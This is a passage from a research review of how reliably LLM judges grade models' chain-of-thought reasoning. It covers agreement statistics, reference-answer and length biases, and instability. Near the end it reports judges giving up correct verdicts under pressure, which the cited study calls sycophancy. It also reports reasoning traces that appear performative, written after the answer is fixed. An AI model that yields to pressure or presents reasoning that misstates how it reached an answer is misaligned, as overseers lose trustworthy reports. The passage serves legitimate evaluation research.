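The data support the second half of that conclusion less firmly than it seems, because the students' average is noisy. If we take alpha as a rough measure of one student's reliability, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with that average would be about √0.23 ≈ 0.48. The judges' weak correlations may therefore be due as much to the students' ratings as to the judges' own.

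Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to a narrow range of ratings, mostly 4s and 5s, and note that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The narrow range probably does lower alpha. But the 87% is weak evidence of agreement, because two people who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would always be within one point.

The judges' advantage in consistency also depended on the criterion. For conciseness, alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. Claude Opus 4.7 rated conciseness about half a point lower than the students did, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated it almost half a point higher. Still, the students and the judges ranked the three prompts used to generate the assessments in the same order. Averages over many outputs can therefore support a comparison even when individual ratings are unreliable, provided that the graders' errors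 don't favour one of the conditions.

### What the task and the label contribute

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a level of agreement between these extremes. GPT-5-mini graded individual steps in answers to questions about medical images, accepting a step if it fitted a reference explanation or helped to reach the right answer. The judge and a human grader agreed on 84.8% of 355 steps.

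| Study | What the graders decided | Percent agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Whether the answer is right | 97.8% | κ = 0.93 |
| Ai and colleagues | Whether the reasoning is fully correct | 94.6% | κ = 0.89 |
| Jung and colleagues | Whether a step is valid | 84.8% | κ = 0.71 |
| Beesetty, human instructions | Whether the model noticed and dropped something | 82.1% | κ = 0.64 |
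| Beesetty, original prompt | Whether the model noticed and dropped something | 50.7% | κ = 0.09 |

Graders have little to interpret when they check an answer against a key. They have more to interpret when they judge a whole solution, but some of their disagreement stays hidden, because two graders can object to different steps and still both call the solution flawed. Grading each step separately reveals that disagreement. In the medical study, however, a step could pass simply by mentioning the right answer, which made part of the task closer to checking an answer.

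Naming the kind of failure is harder because the kinds overlap. In the eleven-language study, 50.1% of failures showed evidence of more than one kind. A program gave each failure a single label by testing for the kinds in a fixed order, and changing only that order raised the share labelled "noticed and dropped" from 26.4% to 76.4%.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) show that agreement with human graders can drop when the same outputs are sorted into more categories. They inserted an error into a correct chain of thought and had the model continue from it. Claude Haiku helped to sort the continuations into three groups: those that ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Two people then graded 500 continuations. Their agreed labels matched the study's labels 76.0% of the time with three groups and 96.2% of the time when the first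 two were merged.

The merged label mostly separates right answers from wrong ones, so the 96.2% agreement on it is close to agreement on whether the answer is right. It is harder for the judge to tell whether a continuation ignored an error or corrected it, and its labels depended heavily on the prompt. Among 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, the share labeled as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the prompt. The human graders had little trouble with this distinction, and agreed with each other on the three-way label with a kappa of 0.93. The prompt that best matched their labels agreed with them 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the original prompt.

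### How far people agree with each other

Human labels can also be uncertain, particularly when graders have to say exactly where reasoning goes wrong. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently grade 18 physics solutions. On average, two annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step contained the first error. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the last figure to 64.3%. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning that the model later abandoned.

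The annotators also rated each solution's coherence and named the type of error. They used one coherence rating in 92.2% of judgements, and two categories accounted for 74.5% of the error types. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions because the answers carried so little information. High agreement on ratings like these can be worthless, because graders who nearly always give the same rating will agree whether or not they have read carefully.

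In the main study, two language models graded every solution through a structured debate. On the solutions that physicists also graded, the models and physicists agreed 95.6% of the time on the answer and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. If the models and physicists each flagged about 45% of the solutions, as in the final labels, the 79.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices.

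The lead author settled the remaining disputes and set the final label for 42 of the 237 solutions. These included 16 of the 24 right answers with flawed reasoning (67%), but only 26 of the other 213 solutions (12%). The labels that matter most for the gap are therefore the least certain. When the answer is right, graders have no wrong answer to alert them to an error in the reasoning. The graders also knew the reference answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the graders to miss subtle errors behind right answers. The next section describes their experiments testing the same influence on judges.

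A judge can agree with a human grader more often than two human graders agree with each other. If two people make independent errors at the same rate and agree 85.9% of the time, each is wrong about 7.6% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them about 92% of the time. A judge that shares some of one grader's mistakes could also reach 92% agreement with that grader, so agreement with a single grader can't distinguish it from a perfect judge.

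### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Disagreement between two judges shows that at least one is wrong. Judges can also agree and both be wrong, because two judges that miss the same kind of flaw will agree about every output that contains it.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' labels with labels derived from a model's internal activations. At each step of the written reasoning, they estimated how strongly the model already favoured the correct answer. They used rules to identify five kinds of mismatch between this estimate and the text. In the most common kind, which made up 58.0% of detections, the model kept writing reasoning after the estimate had stopped changing. In another, the model settled on the answer at least two steps before stating it.

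Three LLM judges from different model families labelled 300 examples with these five categories. All three gave the same label in 71.0% of cases, and AC1 was 0.78. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.36, because 82% of the labels were "settled early". The judges' majority label matched the activation-based label in 24% of cases. If the activation-based labels had been evenly spread over the five categories, always answering "settled early" would have matched 20%.

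Li, Yang and colleagues interpret the mismatch as evidence that text alone is a poor basis for oversight. Reasoning written after a model's answer is fixed looks like ordinary deliberation, so a judge without access to the activations has no basis for labeling it differently.

They also give more mundane explanations for the mismatch between the judges and the detectors. The judges chose one label for a whole example, while the detectors counted individual steps, and a model that settles early may write dozens more steps that count under the other label. The categories overlap, and an algorithm, not a person, supplied the comparison labels. The judges also saw summary signals from the detection method, so the test did not measure only what a reader can infer from the text. The test shows that judges can agree with each other without matching another standard, but it can't establish which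 set of labels is correct.

Three people who labelled 100 examples with the help of similar signals reached an AC1 agreement score of 0.71. Li, Yang and colleagues don't report how often those labels matched the activations, so there is no evidence that people would have done better than the judges.

### What a validation sample must contain

A human-graded sample needs enough right answers with flawed reasoning to support a measurement of the gap. Estimating a judge's sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 such answers. If 20% of right answers have flawed reasoning, a random sample of about 300 right answers would contain that many. If the share is 4.3%, as it was for the uncompressed model on AIME, the sample would need about 1,400. The 24 cases in the physics study are too few for a precise estimate, because a judge that caught 12 of them could have a true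 sensitivity from about 29% to 71%.

Grading a larger share of the outputs that the judge flagged than of those it passed reduces the work for human graders, but it makes the judge appear to catch more of the flaws than it does unless the researchers adjust for the selection. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 solutions with right answers, and people grade all 100 of those plus 100 of the 900 it passed. They find flaws in 70 of the flagged solutions and 5 of the passed ones. In the graded sample, the judge caught 70 of 75 flawed solutions, or 93%. But 5 flawed solutions in 100 passed ones imply about 45 in all 900, so the judge caught about 70 of 115, or 61%.

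The people who grade the sample should not see the judge's verdicts, and at least two should grade each output so that any disagreement between them is visible. Measured agreement also depends on how researchers treat uncertain cases. In the eleven-language study, leaving out the 21 solutions marked unclear gave a kappa of 0.66 between the two groups of people. Counting those solutions as examples of the failure would have lowered it to 0.47.

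Finally, a study needs enough cases from every condition it compares, since a judge may be more accurate on one model, language or method than on another. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, which were the ones in which the models did best, the judge and the native speakers applied the failure label at nearly the same rate, 62.1% and 58.6%. With all eleven languages, the judge's rate was 66.2% and the native speakers' was 36.6%.

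Judges can also agree on the direction of a change but not its size. Jung and colleagues trained models to avoid early mistakes, using GPT-5-mini's verdicts as part of the training signal. After training, the share of outputs whose first invalid step came early fell by 45 percentage points when GPT-5-mini graded them and by 33 when GPT-5.4 did. Only human grades of outputs from before and after training could show which figure is closer to the truth.

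Even a sample of 400 can leave few outputs for each condition. If the KV-compression sample were split evenly among the uncompressed model and the eleven compression methods, each would have about 33 graded outputs, or about eight per task, and only some of those would be right answers with flawed reasoning. The overall kappa of 0.89 is good evidence that the judge could apply the grading rule, but it doesn't rule out that the judge was stricter with some methods' outputs than with others'.

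## How the final answer sways the grading of the reasoning

Right answers usually come from sound reasoning, so a judge can grade most solutions correctly by looking only at the answer. This shortcut fails on right answers with flawed reasoning, which are the only outputs counted in the gap. A judge that passes every solution with a right answer will find a gap of zero for any model.

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues measured how much judges rely on the final answer. Of its 237 solutions, 24 have the right answer but flawed reasoning.

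### What judges gain from knowing the answer

Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, had to judge whether each solution contained an error and, if so, identify the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues varied the information they gave the judges about the correct answer. When they described the reference answer as correct, they also warned the judges that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. The table shows averages over the eight judges, with a simple rule for comparison.

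| What the judge receives besides the question and solution | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions whose first error it located |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer-blind) | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| Reference answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Reference answer, described as correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own answer-blind verdict, then the correct answer | 78.3% | 41.8% |
| Rule that only compares answers | 88.8% | 0% |

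The rule in the last row flags a solution whenever its answer differs from the reference. It therefore flags all 83 wrong answers, which are 77.6% of the 107 flawed solutions, and passes 100% of the 130 sound ones. These two rates average 88.8%, which is higher than any of the eight judges' answer-blind scores. But the rule misses all 24 flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

The judges improved for a similar reason. With the trusted reference, they flagged on average 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B then flagged 96.2% of them, almost as many as Fable 5 (98.8%), although its answer-blind balanced accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 84.4% for Fable 5. A weak judge can flag these solutions even if it can't follow the physics, because a mismatch with the reference shows that there is an error somewhere.

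Of the 24 right answers with flawed reasoning, the judges flagged an average of about 52% without the reference and 44% with it. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the reference may have made the judges worse at finding these errors or had no effect, and there is no evidence that it helped.

With the reference, the judges also passed more of the sound solutions, 75.7% instead of 65.5%. The two changes nearly cancel, so balanced accuracy on the 154 solutions with right answers rose only from 58.6% without the reference to 59.7% with it. Guessing would give 50%. The reference led the judges to pass more of these solutions but made them hardly any better at telling sound ones from flawed ones.

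The final answer also swayed judges who first graded a solution without the correct answer and then learned it. Of the solutions they had passed, they then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of those with right answers and flawed reasoning. They also withdrew some correct flags. Compared with a control in which judges reconsidered without seeing the answer, withdrawals rose by 41.4 points on sound solutions and by 18.9 points on right answers with flawed reasoning.

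### Swapping the reference answer

Errors behind right answers may simply be harder to find than errors behind wrong ones. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues had seven of the eight judges grade solutions that were kept the same while only the reference changed.

Judges graded 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that each solution's own answer was correct. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no reference answer. They were passing errors that they could find by themselves. In 177 cases, a judge had correctly named the faulty step when grading answer-blind. Judges passed 2 of these cases when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

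The reverse experiment gave the judges 50 sound solutions, each with a wrong answer presented as the known correct one. The wrong answer came from another model's solution to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the judge placed the error at a step before the conclusion, so it was objecting to reasoning that the study had labelled sound. A specific objection from a judge is therefore weak evidence that it found the problem by checking the steps.

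Stronger judges were no less susceptible to a false reference answer. Without a reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer solutions and Fable 5 flagged 83.3%. When the reference matched the solution's wrong answer, they flagged 26.8% and 19.2%, less than any other judge in the experiment flagged without a reference.

Judges of other tasks can be misled in a similar way. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it calls a software tool, such as the vehicle ID in a car rental. For 59 wrong values, they also gave the judges excerpts from the agent's history containing the same value. All four judges then gave these values higher scores on average, and three accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59. The fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2.

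Judges don't always follow a reference, however. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked thirteen models to grade against the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but only 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements, often rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what a judge already believed. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 percentage points on the same science questions.

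These results are compatible if judges rely on a reference most when they can't check it against their own knowledge. Many judges know basic science facts but can't solve physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is untested.

### The errors behind the 24 right answers

Only 24 solutions had right answers but flawed reasoning, so each one accounts for about 4 percentage points of the share flagged. Most of the errors were also harmless. Eight were in explorations or were repaired before the conclusion, seven were in side claims, and seven were algebra or arithmetic slips that didn't affect the result.

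Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge would make a resonance frequency go up or down. The model argued that an amplitude would fall, and answered "down", which was right because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency. If the study had counted only these two solutions, its gap would have been 0.8 points instead of 10.

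The average share flagged fell in all four groups when the judges received the true reference, so the repaired errors alone don't explain the lack of improvement. But two solutions are far too few to show how judges handle the most serious kind of error. The labels for these 24 solutions are also the least certain in the study, as the previous section explained.

The swapped-reference results are more reliable because the main experiment used solutions with wrong answers, which almost certainly contain an error, and compared verdicts on the same solution under different references. The experiment shows that the reference strongly affects verdicts on reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often judges miss flawed reasoning when the reference is correct.

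### Is it reasonable to trust the reference?

Yeadon and colleagues accept that it is not necessarily irrational for a judge to use a reference it has been told is correct. In their data, 45% of all solutions were flawed, but only 16% of those with right answers were. A judge that learns the answer is right therefore has good reason to treat the reasoning as less likely to be flawed. In the swapped-reference experiment, the judges went wrong because they relied on references they had been told were correct.

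This is a good defence of the judge's verdict as a guess about a single solution, but not of using such verdicts to measure the gap, because the purpose of the study is to measure how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. A judge with a low prior for this share will tend to report a low figure. If a new training method raised the share, that prior would hide part of the increase.

Reference answers treated as "known correct" are also sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically defective. They used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions in the study. Without these corrections, a model that had memorised a wrong benchmark answer would have matched the reference, and the judges would have been more likely to pass its reasoning.

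### Noticing an error and penalising it

Current judges can usually recognise nonsense behind a right answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed judges two solutions to the same problem, both with the right answer, and asked which was better. They then replaced the better solution's reasoning with nonsense, which in one case derived a pen's price from unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. After this change, the judge should prefer the other solution.

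Across 500 problems, five language models from 2026 failed to change their verdict in 2% to 10% of cases, after adjustment for chance. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which graded reasoning in MATCHA, was 35%. These figures are probably too high, because every unchanged verdict counts as a failure, even when the judge had preferred the other solution from the start, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did for about 14% of the original pairs. The test is also easier than ordinary grading, because the errors are absurd and the judge can compare the flawed solution with a sound one.

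Real mistakes are less obvious, and judges may excuse them even after finding them. For *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts graded 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students. Four models then graded the same work with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The most accurate model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score on 37.9% of the solutions and was at least two points off on 26.3%. On a sample of 50 solutions, a second human grader matched the expert's score on 82% and was never two points off.

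In one trigonometry problem, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the solution 2 out of 14 points because the later work concerned the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake and called it a major error, but awarded 11 points. It gave credit for the later steps and noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

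In a geometry problem, the student reached the right area without showing how the triangle's sides followed from the given conditions. The expert gave the solution 9 out of 14, while Gemini gave it full marks on the grounds that the words "By the Law of Cosines" implied the missing algebra.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge tends to be lenient when a solution looks plausible or ends correctly. But their study did not isolate the effect of the right answer, and general leniency explains at least some of the overscoring. For example, in a problem about sequences, Gemini identified two errors, one of which made the final sum wrong, and still gave 10 points where the expert gave 5. When Gemini was told to verify the work before scoring it, the share of its scores that were at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

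These errors may not be as large for chains of thought. When the same judges graded solutions written by language models, Gemini's grades were off by at least two points only 12.8% of the time. But the examples show that a judge's verdict can contradict its explanation. A study of the gap should check for outputs that the judge labels sound after describing an error in them.

### When the reasoning sways the verdict on the answer

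The reasoning also influences how judges grade the final answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether an answer was correct, first without and then with the reasoning that led to it. The judges had no reference answer.

Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 57.8% without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% with it. In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it saw the reasoning, and its verdicts were correct more often.

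More convincing reasoning misled the stronger judges too. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 52.8% of DeepSeek's answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 48.8%. With the reasoning, those rates rose to 91.6% and 69.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when its answers were wrong.

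They also tested the effect of fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were unchanged. When the same statements came at the end, the rate fell only to 39.2%.

When an LLM judge also checks the answers, persuasive reasoning may lead it to accept a wrong one, which raises measured accuracy. If a separate judge then finds the flaw in the reasoning, the measured gap widens because the output counts as a right answer with flawed reasoning, when the answer is actually wrong. If the second judge misses the flaw, the output counts as fully correct. Using an answer key or hiding the reasoning from the judge that checks the answers should reduce this problem.

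### Grading without the reference answer

These findings support checking the answer and the reasoning separately. A program, or a judge that doesn't see the reasoning, should compare the answer with the key. The judge that grades the reasoning should see the question and the solution but not the reference answer. The study should then report that judge's sensitivity and specificity only on solutions with right answers, because including wrong answers can make even a rule that grades reasoning by the answer alone look good.

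Judges wrongly flag more sound solutions when grading is answer-blind. In the physics study, 16% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. At the average error rates, the answer-blind judges would report about 37%, and the same judges with the trusted reference about 27%. The reference brings the estimate closer to the true rate here because flaws are rare and it makes judges pass more solutions.

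If half of the right answers had flawed reasoning and the error rates stayed the same, the answer-blind judges would flag 43% of them as flawed and the judges with the reference would flag 34%. The answer-blind figure would then be closer to the truth. Neither set of judges is accurate enough to use without correction, and a later section covers how to correct their figures.

Stronger judges raise fewer false alarms. When answer-blind, Fable 5 passed 96.1% of the sound solutions, while Qwen3-32B passed only 38.0%. Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably, since checking every step usually takes more skill than judging the answer. A sensible first test for an answer-blind judge is therefore how well it answers the questions itself.

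But a judge that can solve the question may work out its own reference answer and use the same shortcut. Answer-blind grading also leaves the solution's conclusion visible. Yeadon and colleagues tried hiding the conclusion by showing judges one step at a time, and balanced accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.4%. This method also gave judges a new chance to wrongly flag an error at every step, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion.

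Some comparisons give similar results whether or not the judge is given the reference answer. In the medical distillation study described earlier, the share of steps with errors rose by a similar amount after training in both cases. Grading a sample with and without the reference answer is an easy way to check whether a study's conclusion depends on it.

If a judge needs the reference answer to follow the material, it can grade the solution without the reference first, then revise its verdict with it. In the physics study, this order gave the best results for locating the first error. Researchers can compare the two verdicts to find flags the judge withdrew when the final answer matched the reference, and have people check those solutions. Yeadon and colleagues also recommend repeating some of the grading with a false reference. If many verdicts on the same solutions change, the judge is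 relying heavily on the reference.

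## Other biases and instability in judges' verdicts

Features unrelated to whether reasoning is correct, such as its length or its place in the prompt, can also change a judge's verdict. Those that make a judge more lenient lower its sensitivity and shrink the measured gap, while those that make it stricter lower its specificity and widen the gap. Most of the recent experiments on these biases asked judges to choose the better of two answers rather than grade a chain of thought, so the claims below about whether each bias shrinks or widens the gap are inferences.

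### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts may favour the first or the second because of its position. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested this on 2,092 questions. Each question had a correct answer and a flawed one, in which GPT-4o had inserted a single error, such as an invented fact or a reversed logical relation. The researchers added two rewritten versions of each pair, one in a more formal style and one with a longer flawed answer. Seven judges then compared the answers in each of the resulting 6,276 pairs in both orders. The table shows results for five of the judges.

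| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |

A common remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes. With GPT-4o-mini, this would keep 80.9% of the pairs, and the verdict would be wrong on about a quarter of those. Swapping the order exposes only errors that depend on order, so it misses cases where the judge overlooks the same mistake both times.

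The order of the texts could bias a judge that compares new reasoning with the original, as in a design like MATCHA's, but it can't bias the choice between two solutions if the judge reads only one at a time. A preference for the original's position would make the new reasoning look worse and widen the measured gap, while a preference for the other position would shrink it. Swapping the two texts on a sample would show whether either effect is present.

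### Length and style

A judge may treat length as a sign of care. When Li, Liu and colleagues padded the flawed answer to about twice its length, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly both with and without the padding on only 51.0% of pairs, compared with 92.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more formal style had less effect, and the seven judges were right on both versions of 82.8% to 96.0% of pairs. The researchers' general procedure for testing style rewrites both answers, so it doesn't show whether a judge would prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one.

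Extra content may also distract a judge from omissions. In a harder set of answer pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each right answer and one or two true statements to each wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy on this set, 76.3%. But on the 30 pairs where the wrong answer left out an essential condition, it scored 36.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The sample is too small to show that it was worse than guessing, but a judge chosen for its overall accuracy may still be poor at noticing omissions, a common flaw in derivations.

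These results suggest that judges will miss some flaws in long, fluent reasoning, which will shrink the measured gap, especially for models that write a lot. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, plausible reasoning similarly led judges to accept wrong answers.

When a judge checks every step, length can instead count against a solution. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, independently of the others, it would flag about 5% of sound solutions with five steps and 79% of those with 154 steps. Those step counts are the average solution lengths in two of the studies described earlier. A model that writes longer solutions would therefore seem to have a wider gap between answer accuracy and reasoning consistency, even if its reasoning were just as good.

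### Preference for related models

A judge may favour text from its own model family because the text resembles what it would have written. It may also share the writer's mistakes, since a model that has learned a false rule is likely to use it when solving a problem and accept it when grading one. Either effect would make the gap look smaller for models in the judge's family than for others.

Li, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that should have revealed a strong preference for Claude's writing. For 200 questions, they kept the correct answers but replaced GPT-4o's flawed answers with new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a judge with that preference should have chosen wrong answers more often. All seven judges did worse, but the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders fell least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its share fell by 12.5 points, compared with 19.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5,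 14.2 and 17.2 for two Gemini models, and 30 to 34 for the rest. Stronger judges generally had smaller drops, which could mask a small preference.

The same study includes a small test closer to grading reasoning. The judges had to explain their choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether each explanation identified the planted error. In a sample of 26 explanations by Claude models, it accepted 50%, while GPT-4o accepted 69% and a human grader 73%. Li, Liu and colleagues infer that any family effect made Claude Sonnet 4.6 stricter with Claude models. But they had deliberately included every explanation it rejected and only some of those it accepted, which makes it look stricter than it was.

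Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models check their own reasoning. In one test, a model had to give a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason, then judge whether the result fitted that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two steps averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 when both the answer and the reason were meant to be wrong. Models may therefore be worse at recognising their own flawed reasoning when the answer is right. Some of the disagreement could also arise because the model failed to write a flawed reason in the first step. The models didn't grade one another's reasoning, so the test measures self-consistency, not self-preference.

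### Similarity to a reference, and stray text

A judge may penalise valid reasoning because it differs from a reference (see the discussion of MATCHA). This would widen the measured gap between answer accuracy and reasoning consistency, and in a perturbation study it could look like a loss of robustness.

References help some judges overall. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on choosing between pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for judges. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning tasks from 77.1% to 85.7%. But it lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy slightly on those tasks, and from 64.0% to 57.1% on ordinary chat. These figures combine the benefit of a reference with any harm it does to the judging of valid answers that differ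 from it. Separating the two would require testing judges on sound solutions that differ from the reference, or having them judge the same solution against two different valid references.

A related problem can arise when a model copies one of MATCHA's inserted fragments into its reasoning without being misled by it, unlike in the balloon example. If the judge penalises the fragment itself, the measured gap widens.

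The closest measurements of how copied fragments affect judges come from tests that put irrelevant text in other places. Jayarao and colleagues inserted irrelevant remarks, such as a claim that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter. Their 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts 89.2% of the time, or 93.8% if it reasoned before deciding. In Tu and colleagues' test, irrelevant statements at the start of a chain of thought had a much larger effect on GPT-4o. Researchers running a perturbation study could check for this effect by deleting copied fragments that play no part in the argument and grading the reasoning again.

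### Random noise and repeated grading

Verdicts can also change when the solution and the prompt stay the same. Repeated grading reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove bias, and it can make a judge miss some kinds of flaws more often. Suppose a judge catches one kind of flaw 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the two are equally common. A single grading catches 55% of flaws. If the judge grades each solution five times and the majority decides, it catches 94% of the first kind and 16% of the second, which is still 55% overall.

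*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often nine frontier models changed their verdicts under conditions that should make no difference. The researchers ran the same task ten times, ran it with ten different random strings in the prompt, and presented the same two opposing arguments in both orders. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The researchers chose mostly borderline cases of unsafe content, toxicity, AI-written text and political bias, so clear-cut cases would probably give lower rates. They did not test mathematical reasoning.

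Even random changes in verdicts can change the measured gap. In the first section's example, 600 of the 750 right answers had sound reasoning and 150 had flawed reasoning. If 5% of correct verdicts flipped at random, the judge would flag 30 sound solutions and miss about 8 flawed ones, and the measured gap would rise from 15 points to about 17. Random flips like these widen the gap whenever most of the right answers have sound reasoning.

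Small changes to a judge's instructions can also change its ratings. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos and line breaks to the prompt and replaced some words with synonyms. They measured how far the relation between ratings and estimated quality shifted, treating values below 0.1 as acceptable. When GPT-4o rated summaries, it was stable on relevance, consistency and fluency, with values of 0.05 or 0.06, but not on coherence, where the value was 0.29.

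Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, released software that alters the text under evaluation and checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. They tried it on four judges, usually with about ten texts per test. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score for 35.0% to 52.5% of texts after layout changes and 60.0% after paraphrasing. They conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording do.

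Their other results make this doubtful. Unchanged copies of the essays scored only 37.5%, so layout may have had little to do with the failures. On responses to requests involving national security risks, the pattern reversed, and scores were 72.5% to 82.5% after layout changes and 57.5% after paraphrasing. Samples of ten are too small to show whether layout or wording matters more. The harness is most useful as a template because it includes unchanged copies, which show how much disagreement exists before the text is altered.

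### Inconsistent preferences

Noise and order bias can also make a judge's verdicts contradict each other, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that detects such contradictions without human labels. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may declare a tie. The first score is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking.

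In the easy version, six models of different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so the answers were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of thirteen judges, changed its verdict on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 14.3% and 43.6%, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both models. On the hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed about four changes out of 30 to produce a consistent ranking.

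These rates are not error rates, because a change from "better" to "tie" counts as inconsistent and some of the hard answers may be equally good. They also combine order bias with random noise. Repeating each comparison in the same order would separate the two.

Feng and colleagues suggest that consistency can be used as a proxy for accuracy, because the models that changed their verdicts more also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation of 0.89). The proxy works for comparing these thirteen models, but making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on both Sage measures, provided no two answers had the same length.

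### Verdicts under challenge

Judges change their verdicts far more often when someone objects. *Jagged Judges* followed each verdict with up to ten challenges. A false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed immediately overturned about 27% of verdicts. Judges kept only about half of their original verdicts after ten rounds with another model that adapted its arguments to their replies. Stability under repetition didn't predict stability under challenge. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed only 2% of its verdicts in the repetition and reordering tests, but 44% under sustained pressure.

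Under scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct label, and under adaptive arguments 70% did. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to give in to the user. But a judge whose verdicts are mostly correct will usually become less accurate by changing them. For example, if 60% of its verdicts are correct and it reverses some at random, about 60% of the reversals will be mistakes. Pressure made the judges less accurate, but these figures don't show that they gave up correct verdicts more readily than incorrect ones.

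Most studies of the gap ask the judge only once, so this instability doesn't affect them directly. It does affect designs that ask a judge to reconsider or have several judges debate. If researchers challenge only the verdicts that pass a solution, they will produce extra flags and widen the gap, while challenging only the flags will shrink it. They can avoid biasing the gap in either direction by asking the judge, in neutral words, to reconsider both kinds of verdict.

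### What improves a single judge

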